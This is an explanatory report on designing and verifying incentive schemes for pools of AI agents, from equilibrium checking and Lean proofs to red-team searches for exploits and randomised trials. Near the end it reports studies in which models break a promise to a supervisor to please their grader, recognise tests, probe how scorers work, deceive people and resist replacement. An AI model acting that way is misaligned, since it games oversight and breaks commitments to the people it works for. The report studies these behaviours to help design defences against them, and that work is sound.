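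In the first row, four-fifths of the gain disappears, and the contracts leave the designer worse off in nearly half of the games. The researchers suggest that the network may have learned to exploit the predictor's errors. They propose continuing to train the predictor on the games that the network produces, so that its errors don't stay in the same place. Further local search using the exact solver raised the gain in the first row from 0.05 to 0.29. But an exact solver only corrects errors in computing the equilibrium, not errors in how the model represents the agents' costs or options.

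The junk-fix example shows how this can happen. Suppose the company currently pays 1 point per fix and receives 2 junk fixes. Its simulator models junk as rising in proportion to the price, as 2p instead of 2p². The two formulas agree at the current price, so the simulator matches the company's records and gives the correct value of 36. The best price in the simulator is 2, with a predicted value of 48. When the company raises its price to 2, it receives 8 junk fixes instead of the predicted 4, and the value stays at 36. Raising the price only halfway, to 1.5, would have given 41. The further a search moves from the conditions behind the data, the more the result depends on parts of the model that nobody has checked.

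When a search compares many schemes, even a simulator that is right on average tends to overestimate the scheme that scores highest, through regressional failure. If the true values of 100 schemes and the simulator's errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 10 points, the scheme with the highest simulated value will appear about 35 points better than average but will really be about 18 points better.

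Zheng and colleagues argue that their approach escapes the Lucas critique because the agents adapt to each policy, but this holds only for responses the simulation includes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the ranking of tax schedules depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on agents having no responses outside the modelled actions. The simulated agents could move income between years, but real taxpayers can also hide it or leave the country.

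A designer can allow for some model error by choosing the scheme that does best under the worst disturbance within a given range. *Robust Incentive Stackelberg Mean Field Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Game with Model Uncertainty* (Xiang and Shi, 2026) does this for a leader with many similar followers. The method requires linear dynamics and quadratic costs, and it assumes that the disturbance affects only the leader's own situation. The resulting scheme wouldn't protect against followers who have an option that the model leaves out.

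### When a simple rule is preferable

Most of the benefit often comes from including the right responses in the model rather than from finding the exact optimum. In the junk-fix example, anticipating junk raises the company's value from 18.75 to about 41. Any price between 1.2 and 1.8 achieves at least 95% of that, so the company could do nearly as well by trying a few round numbers as by running an elaborate search. The grid search in Karten and colleagues' experiment is similar, though it started from rates the language model had found, so it might have done worse alone.

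A simple rule is also easier to explain and check. Zheng and colleagues say they can't give an intuitive explanation of their planner's tax schedules. People who don't understand a schedule may not respond to it as the simulated agents did, and a regulator would struggle to tell whether an odd rate reflects a real feature of the economy or a fault in the simulator. If agents may have options the designer doesn't know about, Dai and Toikka's results favour simple shares of the group's output over a scheme tuned to a detailed model.

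Computing a scheme makes more sense when the agents interact in ways that simple formulas can't capture, the designer has seen how they respond across the range of rules it is considering, and the computed scheme still beats a simple rule in a model that wasn't used to find it. Large auctions with software bidders may meet these conditions. The repair company can put copies of its own agents into the simulation instead of guessing how they would behave, but it can't do the same for the newcomers, who submitted the junk in the example.

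## Proving properties of a scheme before it is used

A simulation covers only the cases that someone runs. A proof can cover every case at once, though only within a model of the scheme, and the designer first has to decide what to prove. Four kinds of guarantee are common:

- Dominance: the intended behaviour is best for each agent, whatever the others do. If the intended behaviour is honest reporting, economists call the scheme strategy-proof.
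- Every equilibrium: the scheme has at least one equilibrium, and all its equilibria meet a stated requirement.
- Some equilibrium: at least one equilibrium meets the requirement.
- Bounded gain: no agent can gain more than a stated amount by departing alone from the intended behaviour. The amount is an upper limit on exploitability.

Suppose the repair company requires at least 30 working repairs a day. Everyone working thoroughly produces 40, and everyone writing quick patches produces 20.

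| Guarantee | Reviewers can check 60 submissions | Reviewers can check 100 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough work is dominant | Fails | Holds |
| Every equilibrium meets the requirement | Fails | Holds |
| Some equilibrium meets the requirement | Holds | Holds |
| No agent gains by leaving the thorough pattern alone | Holds | Holds |

Dominance is the strongest of these if the intended behaviour is strictly better than every alternative, because it is then the only equilibrium. If an alternative can do equally well, other equilibria may exist. Suppose two agents value a test slot at 9 and 4 points, and the higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. This auction is strategy-proof because honest bidding is never worse than any other bid. But if the agent with the lower value bids 20 and the other bids 0, neither can gain by changing its bid, and the slot goes to the agent that values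 it less.

A small bound on what agents can gain by deviating doesn't guarantee that they will stay close to the intended behaviour. If thorough work always earned 20 points and quick patches always earned 20.5, everyone doing thorough work would have an exploitability of only 0.5, yet the only equilibrium would be for everyone to write quick patches.

A claim about every equilibrium can also be true merely because no equilibrium exists. In the inspection game, no pair of fixed choices by the solver and the auditor is an equilibrium, so in a model that allows only fixed choices, it is technically true that every equilibrium is free of violations. Brice (2026), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, calls this problem the temptation of chaos. In one of the thesis's examples, a player who always receives 0 counts as having a guarantee of more than 1, because the game has no equilibrium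 of the required kind. Brice proposes finding the smallest gain from deviating that agents would have to forgo for a stable pattern to exist, then checking every pattern that is stable to that degree. In the example, this gives the correct answer of 0.

### Checking systems whose agents are rational

Engineers verify much of their hardware and software by model checking. They describe a system as a set of states with moves between them, and a program checks whether every possible run meets a requirement. They often write the requirement in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until". One requirement for the repair pool might be that whenever an agent submits a patch, a reviewer eventually tests it.

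Rational verification checks only the runs of a system that agents could produce in equilibrium, ignoring those that would happen only if agents acted against their own interests. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool for this called EVE, the Equilibrium Verification Environment. The user describes the system and gives each agent a goal in LTL. EVE can then determine whether an equilibrium exists and whether a property holds in some or every equilibrium, and it can write out strategies for the agents. It compared well with other tools in the paper's tests. EVE assumes that every agent sees the whole state of the system and doesn't act at random.

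Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, explain how to recognise an equilibrium run when each agent either achieves its goal or fails:

1. Choose which agents will fail.
2. For each of them, find the states from which all the other agents, acting together, can keep it from its goal for good.
3. Look for a run that meets the requirement, achieves the remaining agents' goals, and sends any failing agent that departs from it into one of those states.

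On such a run, the successful agents have nothing more to gain and the failing ones can't do better. But the run may depend on threats that the other agents wouldn't want to carry out, such as halting all repairs to punish one member. Subgame-perfect equilibrium, a stricter concept, rules out such threats by requiring each agent's strategy to remain a best response after any sequence of earlier moves.

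#### How hard the problem is

When the goals and the requirement are all written in LTL, deciding whether some equilibrium meets the requirement is 2EXPTIME-complete. It is therefore among the hardest problems solvable in roughly 2^(2ⁿ) steps, where n is the size of the description. That limit is about four billion steps when n is 5, and it squares each time n increases by 1. Ordinary LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete, so the memory it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of n, though it may still take a long time.

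Simpler goals and requirements make rational verification easier. One option is to write them in GR(1), a part of LTL for statements of the form "if these things keep happening, those things keep happening". Another is to have agents maximise their average payoff over a long run.

| Agents' goals | Requirement | Difficulty of finding a suitable equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete |
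| GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | Polynomial time if the number of agents is fixed |
| Average payoff | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| Average payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete |

Agents that earn points, like those in the repair pool, fit the last two rows. But these results are relative to the size of the description, which has to list what happens after every combination of actions. Rajasekaran and Vardi (2025) point out in *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* that this list grows exponentially with the number of agents.

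Hidden information is a more serious obstacle. When more than two agents can't see everything, the general problem with LTL goals is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. The repair agents can't see how carefully the others work, so the general methods aren't guaranteed to give an answer for them.

Checking one given pattern of behaviour is usually easier than checking every equilibrium. Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2023), in *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games*, studied five types of game. Checking a fully specified pattern takes polynomial time in all five. Checking every rational response to a strategy is undecidable in one type and at least coNP-hard in three others, which makes a fast general method unlikely for those three. For the fifth, nobody knows whether an algorithm exists.

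Even a single pattern is harder to check when a game includes random events. Rajasekaran and Vardi study such games with a fixed number of rounds. They show that checking whether a pattern is an ordinary equilibrium is EXPTIME-complete, as hard as computing a subgame-perfect equilibrium from scratch. Subgame perfection is stricter because it rules out empty threats, but checking it needs only polynomial memory, so a designer may find it easier to check.

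### Counting the cases in the repair pool

With five actions each, the 20 repair agents have about 9.5 × 10¹³ joint choices, and a computer checking a million a second would need three years to check them all. If the agents are interchangeable, only the number taking each action matters, which leaves 10,626 cases. Finding every equilibrium in which no agent randomizes then takes 177,100 comparisons of an agent's payoff before and after it switches actions, which a laptop can do in well under a second.

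Agents are interchangeable only if they have the same abilities, access and pay rules. Copies of one model may qualify. With ten copies each of two different models, the number of cases rises to 1,002,001, which is still manageable.

| Departures from one given pattern | Number to check |
|---|---|
| By a single agent | 80 |
| By two agents together | 3,040 (190 pairs with 16 joint changes each) |
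| By any group, if agents differ | About 9.5 × 10¹³ |
| By any group, if everyone starts with the same action and agents are interchangeable | 10,625 |

Twenty agents can form 1,048,555 different groups of two or more, and each group can deviate from the scheme in many ways. The designer of a scheme for a large pool of dissimilar agents will therefore have to rule out collusion with a general argument rather than by checking every case.

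Enumeration can also miss equilibria in which agents choose at random. With the original two options and 60 careful reviews a day, checking only fixed choices finds the thorough and quick equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each agent randomly chooses to write quick patches on about a quarter of days. The chance that at least six of the other 19 agents write quick patches on the same day is then about one in three, so quick patches earn an average of 20 points, the same as thorough work. The pool produces about 35 working repairs a day in this equilibrium.

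A general argument can make it unnecessary to check every combination of choices. If reviewers can check 100 submissions carefully, 20 agents writing at most five each can never overload them. A thorough agent then always earns 20 points and a quick one always earns 10. This argument covers every joint choice, every randomised strategy and every group of agents. A designer who can adjust the rules to allow such a short proof will often do better than one who applies powerful software to complicated rules.

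### Designing the equilibrium

When a check finds a bad equilibrium, the designer can try to remove it by changing the payoffs. *Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2019) studies a designer who has a limited budget for subsidies and assigns them to pairs of agents and states. A subsidy scheme achieves weak implementation if at least one equilibrium under it meets the designer's requirement, and strong implementation if at least one equilibrium exists and all of them meet it.

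For agents that maximise their average payoff, weak and strong implementation are both PSPACE-complete when the requirement is in LTL. With a GR(1) requirement, weak implementation is NP-complete and strong implementation is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. With 20 agents, two states (careful review and skimming) and a budget of 60 whole points, there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ possible subsidy schemes.

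The budget counts every subsidy on offer, even if no agent ever collects it. This rules out some schemes that would award few points in practice. The earlier offer of 21 extra points for thorough work awards no points once everyone has switched, but it would use at least 420 points of such a budget. The model also assumes that the designer knows the whole game.

*Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games* (Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge, 2023) uses taxes instead. Each agent cares first about achieving a goal written in linear temporal logic and only then about its costs, so no tax can make it give up the goal. Deciding whether taxes can make some equilibrium meet the designer's requirement is 2EXPTIME-complete, but the designer needs to test only one scheme, the one that makes every action cost the same after tax. This is enough because agents then care only about their goals, and any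 other taxes can remove equilibria from that game but can't add any.

Making every equilibrium meet the requirement is at least as hard, and nobody has found an upper limit on the difficulty. The designer has to give at least one agent a reason to depart from each bad pattern of behaviour. This isn't always possible, because the departures may require one agent to move from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, and an agent that prefers B to A and C to B can't also prefer A to C. Hyland and colleagues prove that taxes can remove a finite set of bad patterns only if the designer can choose the departures so that no single agent's departures form such a cycle. They also show that taxes based on what has happened so far can succeed where fixed taxes fail.

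### Proofs that a computer checks

People make mistakes in long proofs, so some researchers now write them in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. A single Lean proof can cover any number of agents. Bei, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe *EconCSLib*, a library of more than 1,300 checked results. These include a proof that agents cannot gain by misreporting their preferences to a VCG mechanism, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which limits how far voting rules can resist strategic voting. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) uses Lean to prove that expected utility can represent consistent preferences over risky outcomes.

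Garg (2026) built a separate library, also called *EconCSLib*, by having a language model translate whole research papers into Lean. By July 2026 it covered 20 papers fully and 4 partly, in 986,391 lines of code, none of which Garg wrote. At list prices, the computing for the first 13 papers and about five unfinished ones would have cost around $16,000. The translations revealed no fatal errors, but they did reveal true theorems with faulty proofs and assumptions that the papers had not stated. One theorem, for example, needed certain probabilities to be strictly between 0 and 1.

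Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but can't check that the statement is the one the researcher meant. Garg reports that most errors arise in translating the mathematics into Lean. Sometimes the language model writing the Lean code assumed an intermediate step that it should have proved. A definition can also be wrong while every proof that uses it passes. To catch such errors, one language model translates the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the paper, and another compares the result with the original. Both may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the code, and people had checked few of the translations.

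### Certificates for learned auctions

A neural network can also set the rules of an auction. RegretNet, an influential example, learns to raise revenue while keeping bidders' gains from lying small. But training covers only some of the possible bids, and a bidder might gain more with others. *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (2020) therefore took methods for verifying neural networks and adapted them to learned auctions.

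*Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (Guo, Liu and Conitzer, 2026) obtains exact guarantees for single-item auctions. Such an auction is strategy-proof if raising a winning bid never makes it lose and the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. The winner's bid then doesn't affect the price.

In one method, designers train a very small network to choose the winner of an auction, then use an optimisation program to look for a bidder who wins with one bid but would lose with a higher one. The program covers every possible combination of bids, so if it finds no such case, none exists. If it does find failures, the designers train the network further on them. If failures remain after that, they raise the winner's price to the highest bid at which that bidder would have lost, and cancel the sale if the winner bid less than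 that.

They compared revenue with an upper limit that no strategy-proof auction can exceed:

| Bidders | Shortfall of the new method | Shortfall of RegretNet, made exactly strategy-proof | Shortfall of a second-price auction with a minimum price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.26% | 2.7% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 0.36% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 0.87% | 2.8% | 2.4% |

With five bidders, RegretNet did worse than the simple auction once it had to be exactly strategy-proof. Guo and colleagues explain that violations of strategy-proofness had inflated the original system's revenue. Their method depends on tiny networks, and they tested it with at most five bidders. The number of optimisation problems grows with the square of the number of bidders, so 20 bidders would need 400 problems, compared with 25 for five bidders, and each problem would also be larger.

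#### Why a search gives only a lower bound

If a search finds a departure that gains an agent 3 points, exploitability is at least 3, provided that the 3 points are an exact figure or a reliable average rather than the best of many noisy trials. The search may have missed a better departure, so an upper limit requires a method that covers every departure. If such a method shows that no agent can gain more than 5 points, exploitability is between 3 and 5.

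Testing can also miss profitable collusion. In the original repair pool, a designer could test all 60,439 groups of two to six agents and find none that profits by switching from thorough work to quick patches, even though any group of seven would.

### What the proofs leave out

Every proof depends on the payoffs in the model. The short argument for the larger review team assumes that careful reviewers accept one quick patch in five. If they accepted more than two in five, quick patches would earn more than 20 points a day and the conclusion would be false. Lean would accept a proof based on either figure. The points in the model also don't matter much if an agent puts some other goal first, as in Hyland and colleagues' model.

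Newcomers can invalidate a proof even if the payoff rules stay the same. The same argument assumes 20 agents, and admitting one more brings back the bad equilibrium. If all 21 write quick patches, there are 105 submissions, and the reviewers skim. One agent that returned to thorough work would reduce the total only to 102, so it would earn 20 points instead of 40.

#### Actions missing from the model

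Suppose two agents are colluding, and each would do better by reporting the other, whatever the other does. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which staying silent counts as cooperation. In the standard model, both agents therefore report, and the collusion collapses. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study what changes when the agents are programs that can read each other's code in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*.

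A program could be written to stay silent only if the other program is an exact copy of it. Two such programs both stay silent, and neither player gains by switching to a different program, because the other player's program would then report them. A more flexible program, DupocBot, searches for a proof that the other program will stay silent, and stays silent only if it finds one within a length limit. If the limit is large enough, two copies of DupocBot both stay silent. The proof about the standard model is still correct, but it doesn't apply to these agents.

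Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, so formal methods can handle such agents once the model includes them. They also ran experiments in which programs had only partial information about each other. With greater transparency, equilibria could sustain more cooperation, and more cooperation emerged when successful programs spread through a population. A designer who relies on agents to report each other therefore has reason to limit what they can learn about each other's code.

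#### Rules that a language model interprets

The repair company's rule awards 10 points for each accepted fix but doesn't define what counts as one fix, so a formal model has to define it. If the model treats each fix as indivisible, it excludes an agent that splits one repair into three. Using a language model to decide whether to accept a fix adds another difficulty, because the author's description of the patch can sway the verdict.

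Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, works out how much influence of this kind a scheme can tolerate. Honest reporting remains best if

γ > D + 2Lε

Here γ is how much more an honest report earns than the best dishonest one when the agent can't influence the verdict. D is the most the agent could gain from the decision its report informs, L is how much the payment varies with the verdict, and ε is how much the agent's wording can shift the verdict's probability.

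Suppose γ is 3 points, D is 1 and L is 10. The guarantee holds if the agent's wording can shift the chance of acceptance by less than 10 percentage points. Multiplying all payments by ten raises γ to 30 and L to 100, but it raises the tolerable shift only to 14.5 percentage points, and no increase in payments can raise it above 15. Larger payments can outweigh an agent's interest in the decision, but they also make swaying the judge more profitable.

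Della Penna argues that testing a judge from outside can't certify that ε is small when many different verdicts are possible. The designer has to build in a limit on ε, for example with differential privacy, which restricts how much any one input can change the output. The company could also base a random quarter of verdicts on hidden tests that the author can't influence, which would reduce ε by a quarter. Neither measure prevents collusion or stops an operator from entering many copies of an agent.

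### Whether stronger AI provers would help

Proofs take less work with stronger provers, so a designer can prove a property again after each change to the rules. Stronger provers also expose unstated assumptions, as in Garg's project. They can't make rational verification fast in general, because it is 2EXPTIME-complete, so every method must take an enormous time on some cases. But a good prover may find a short argument, like the one for the larger review team, that avoids the general problem for a particular scheme.

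The omissions are harder to fix, because they concern whether the model matches the world. An AI system can suggest actions that the designer has overlooked, and a prover can then test the scheme against them, but no proof can establish that every possible action has been considered. Bei and colleagues found that AI tools were very effective at routine proof work, but people still had to judge whether a statement captured the economic situation. Better provers may also help agents collude, since a program like DupocBot cooperates only when it can find a proof that its partner will cooperate.

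Proofs that take little effort can also show where a guarantee stops holding. For the larger review team, the company could use a prover to find the limits within which thorough work stays dominant. With the other figures unchanged, the team can have at most 20 agents, and careful review must accept less than 40% of quick patches. The company can monitor both numbers once the scheme is running.

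## Testing a scheme in simulations and staged trials

A proof covers only the actions in its model, so a designer also needs to discover actions that nobody thought to include. One way is to train agents to break the scheme before it goes into use. The designer runs a copy of the scheme, gives the agents the tools they would have in practice, and rewards them only with the scheme's points.

### Searching for exploits

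The results are easiest to interpret if the search starts with one agent and adds others in stages:

1. One agent learns to earn as many points as it can while the others keep behaving as the designer intends.
2. Two agents learn to maximise their combined earnings, first as two authors and then as an author and a reviewer. Larger groups follow.
3. A newcomer joins, with as many identities as its operator can afford.
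4. The whole population learns at once.

After each stage, the designer closes any loopholes and repeats the earlier stages, since a new rule can open a new loophole. The designer should record the proxy, the goal and the harm to outsiders in each run. For the repair pool, these could be the numbers of accepted fixes, working repairs and test jobs, assuming each submission needs one test and each test slows the company's website. In the simulation, the company can plant faults with known solutions and count working repairs directly, which it can't do in practice.

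| Who adapts | What they learn to do | Gain in points | Accepted fixes | Working repairs | Test jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | All write thorough fixes | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| One agent | Splits each repair into three submissions | 40 | 44 | 40 | 44 |
| An author and a reviewer | The reviewer approves five quick patches | 30 | 43 | 39 | 43 |
| A newcomer with five identities | All five write quick patches | 100 | 60 | 45 | 65 |
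| All 20 agents | All write quick patches | 20 each | 80 | 20 | 100 |

(Each row assumes that the company has closed the loopholes in the rows above it.)

With four identities, the newcomer gains nothing from quick patches, because the reviewers can still check all 60 submissions carefully. A fifth identity raises the total to 65, so the reviewers skim, and the newcomer earns 200 points instead of the 100 it would earn from thorough work. Working repairs rise from 40 to 45, which looks like progress, but five honest newcomers would have raised them to 50. The company should therefore compare each result with what the same number of agents would achieve if they worked as intended.

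If the agents are interchangeable, the company can test larger groups, such as the seven that overload the reviewers, with only 19 searches, one for each group size from 2 to 20.

The final stage needs varied starting points. If five or fewer of the 20 agents start out writing quick patches, best responses lead everyone back to thorough work. If seven or more do, everyone ends up writing quick patches, and with six the result depends on who adapts first. If the simulation gives each agent a 10% chance of starting with quick patches, only about 1% of runs will begin with six or more agents writing them, and there is about a one in three chance that none of 100 runs will. The company should therefore also start some runs with every agent writing quick patches.

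A search that finds no loopholes may be too weak to find them. The company can check this by deliberately adding loopholes to the test copy and counting how many the search finds. If it finds only six out of ten, it could easily have missed a real one too. The agents searching should also be at least as capable as those the company expects to face.

### Do simulated agents respond as real ones will?

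*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) advises organisations on testing groups of AI agents. It focuses on validity, including whether a test measures what it claims to measure, gives consistent results and matches what happens in the real world. Because nobody yet understands language models well enough to rely on one method, it recommends combining simulations with records from real use and deliberate attempts to cause failures. The advice covers agents that a single organisation controls and mostly concerns unreliable agents rather than deceptive ones, so a scheme open to outsiders needs further tests.

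As with the junk fixes, a simulation that matches current behaviour may still mispredict the effect of a change, so the company should also test it against a past change. Suppose submissions rose by 15% when the company raised its reward from 8 to 10 points per fix. It can run the simulated agents under both rewards and check whether their submissions rise by a similar amount. If the agents don't respond at all, the simulation is a poor guide to new rewards.

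#### The principal–agent view

In economics, a principal–agent problem arises when a principal delegates work to an agent that has its own aims and knows things the principal doesn't. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that systems in which one AI agent supervises others have this problem. The supervisor doesn't see everything its sub-agents have read and can't predict their behaviour from their parameters. After a decision, it usually gets an explanation written afterwards rather than the reasoning that led to it. As evidence that aims can differ, Rauba and colleagues cite experiments in which models deceived people or resisted being replaced.

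If they are right, designers can draw on decades of economic research. That research distinguishes hidden information, which an agent has before it takes on a task, from hidden action, which it takes afterwards. Screening agents helps with hidden information, while monitoring them or paying them for results helps with hidden action.

In one of the paper's examples, an employer can't see whether a miner works hard. Hard work raises the chance of finding gold from one third to two thirds. The mine yields $2,000 if the miner finds gold and $500 otherwise. If the wage is fixed, the miner slacks off, and the employer expects to earn $1,000. A $100 bonus for finding gold raises the employer's expected profit to about $1,433, provided the miner would work hard for an extra $33 on average.

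The bonus works because the miner wants money. Evidence that a language model has its own aims doesn't show that it wants points, so AI agents may have the same problem even where a bonus in points wouldn't fix it.

#### Do language models follow stated payoffs?

Experiments from 2025 and 2026, in which language models bid in auctions, paid simulated taxes or checked each other's work, give mixed evidence on how closely the models follow payoffs. Payoffs influenced Luo and colleagues' agents more than an explicit rule did, and large deposits nearly ended collusion among Liu and colleagues' models. But those deposits were much smaller than the payoffs should have required, and one of the two models in Albayaydh and Zhao's auctions rarely bid its exact value.

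A larger payoff therefore seems to move behaviour in the expected direction most of the time, but a designer can't calculate by how much. These simulations were all played for points, so they are weak evidence about agents that handle real money for months.

The wording of the options may explain some of the differences. A model might avoid an option labelled "collude" regardless of what it pays. The company can test for this by swapping the payoffs of two options without changing their wording. Suppose an agent chooses quick patches in 70% of runs when they pay more, and in 60% when thorough fixes pay more. Swapping the payoffs then shifts the rate by only 10 percentage points, so the agent must have other reasons for most of its choices.

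### Agents that side with their grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) used a similar exchange to study how models respond to their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. A model that does what its developer wants is hard to tell apart from one that does whatever scores well, because the two behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

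The researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that insists on honesty. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. Any difference in the copies' behaviour shows whose preferences the model follows. Documents about only one party had not worked in earlier trials, because models assumed the other parties wanted the same thing. The researchers also avoided putting the preferences in the prompt, where a model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

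They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, and then either keep the promise or break it to complete a programming task. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards task completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
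|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports showed the same pattern.

The researchers also used harmless preferences, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the models' tendency to side with the grader rose during training, while their choices between users, leadership and the law changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests, and smaller and less consistent on the other two. Training a model specifically to cheat on its tests had a larger effect. It raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

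To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three more models: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. The method identified the right party for all three on short programming tasks, but on the other three tests it showed the user-pleasing model leaning slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this result to that model's training rather than to the method, partly because the original model already favoured graders.

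The results may not carry over to released models, which do get safety training. But they give designers reason to distrust good behaviour in a simulation, since it may depend on the agent's belief that the simulation rewards it. Models can also recognise such tests. One reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that choice. Agents may even try to find out how a test is scored. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, which METR (2026) investigated, the agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the scorer worked, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

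Agents that pursue whatever scores well are also closer to the self-interested agents of economic theory. If training makes models more like this, they should respond more reliably to payments but also be quicker to game a bad proxy.

The company can make its simulation harder to recognise by using real faults from its own records and keeping the scoring program where agents can't reach it. It still needs to find out how agents behave on real work.

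### What an ordinary trial misses

Reid and colleagues recommend increasing a system's exposure to real harm in stages. The repair company could begin with old faults, then have engineers approve every fix, and then apply the scheme to a small part of its live software. At that point it can run a randomised trial, randomly choosing which agents come under the new scheme.

Suppose each agent used to complete 50 tasks a week, and the company now pays a randomly chosen half of the pool for each task. The paid agents now complete 62 tasks each, partly by taking the easiest ones first, so the unpaid agents complete only 42. Comparing the two halves suggests a gain of 20 tasks per agent, but the average across the pool has risen only from 50 to 52.

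The comparison is flawed because the scheme has also changed the unpaid agents' work, so their results don't show what would have happened without it. Comparing the pool with its own past would avoid this error, but the result would also reflect everything else that changed in the meantime, such as a run of easier faults.

Suppose the harm to other agents is proportional to the share of agents the company pays. Weekly tasks per agent would then be:

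| Share of agents paid | Paid agents | Unpaid agents | Difference | Average for the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 50 | – | 50 |
| 25% | 66 | 46 | 20 | 51 |
| 50% | 62 | 42 | 20 | 52 |
| 75% | 58 | 38 | 20 | 53 |
| 100% | 54 | – | – | 54 |

An ordinary trial shows a gain of 20 tasks per agent at any coverage (the share of agents paid), although paying everyone raises output by only 4 tasks per agent. If paying each agent costs as much as 5 tasks are worth, the scheme would lose money at any coverage, but the trial would make it look very profitable.

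### Varying the share of agents in the scheme

The company could learn all of this by running many separate pools and varying the share of paid agents across them. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (Jiang, Imai and Malani, 2020) describes such two-stage trials, in which experimenters randomly assign each group a share of members to treat, then randomly choose those members. Comparing treated and untreated members of the same group gives the direct effect at that share. Comparing untreated members of groups with different shares gives the spillover, which in the table is the fall from 50 to 46, 42 and 38.

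The standard analysis assumes that groups don't affect one another, and that only the number of treated members matters, not which ones they are. Pools of AI agents could easily violate the first assumption. To prevent this, the pools would need separate reviewers, servers and task queues, and no way to exchange messages. During the trial, the developer also couldn't retrain a shared model on what one pool had learned.

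Widely spaced shares make spillovers easier to detect but the average effect harder to estimate. Suppose the company assigns equal numbers of pools to shares of 25%, 50% and 75%. By Jiang and colleagues' formulas, if there are no spillovers and the payment affects every agent equally, it will need 22% more pools to estimate the average effect than if it had paid half the agents in every pool. *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022) finds that when agents affect each other, the best design isn't necessarily to treat whole groups or to treat the same share of every group.

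#### Job placement in France

The best-known trial of this kind tested a French government program that paid private agencies to find work for unemployed graduates. An agency got 25% of its fee for enrolling a job seeker, 40% if that person signed a contract for at least six months, and 35% if they were still employed six months later. The fee didn't depend on what happened to other job seekers, so an agency earned just as much if its client took a job that someone else would have had.

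In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) sorted 235 local labour markets into 47 sets of five similar areas. Within each set, they randomly assigned areas to offer help finding work to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible job seekers, then randomly chose who would get an offer. Eligible job seekers were under 30, had at least two years of higher education and had usually been out of work for six months or more. The main analysis covers 11,806 people who did not report having a job at the start.

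After eight months, people offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than people in the same areas who were not offered it. But those not offered help were 2.1 points less likely to have one than people in areas where nobody got help. That leaves a net gain of 0.4 points from an offer, which could easily be chance. The 2.1-point displacement estimate is also uncertain, since it is significant only at the 10% level.

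Only 43% of those with an offer accepted it. For every 1,000 people who took part, Crépon and colleagues estimate:

| | Long-term jobs |
|---|---|
| Gain to participants, compared with their untreated neighbours | 57 |
| Gain to participants, compared with areas without the programme | 36 |
| Loss among the 2,300 untreated job seekers in the same areas | 48 |

An ordinary trial would have shown only the gain of 57. The programme cost €585 more per participant than the usual service, so €100,000 would have appeared to buy 9.7 jobs. When displacement is included, the estimates show more people losing jobs than gaining them, but they are too imprecise to rule out a small net benefit.

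Displacement was worse where jobs were scarce. In high-unemployment areas, it reduced untreated job seekers' chances of a long-term job by 7.7 percentage points among those who entered the programme as the 2008 recession took hold. It also appeared mainly among men, which the researchers had not expected and could not fully explain.

The trial could not show whether displacement grew with coverage. Eligible graduates made up only 19% of young job seekers on average, so raising coverage from 25% to 75% raised the share of all young job seekers who were offered a place in the program by less than 10 points. Job seekers who weren't eligible may have lost jobs to participants too, but the researchers had no data on them.

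#### How many groups a trial needs

A pool of 20 agents counts as one group for measuring spillovers, however many tasks it completes, because all its untreated members face the same coverage. To compare two levels of coverage, a trial needs roughly

16 × (S / d)²

groups at each level. Here d is the difference the designer wants to detect and S is the standard deviation of the untreated members' average across groups with the same coverage. This gives about an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

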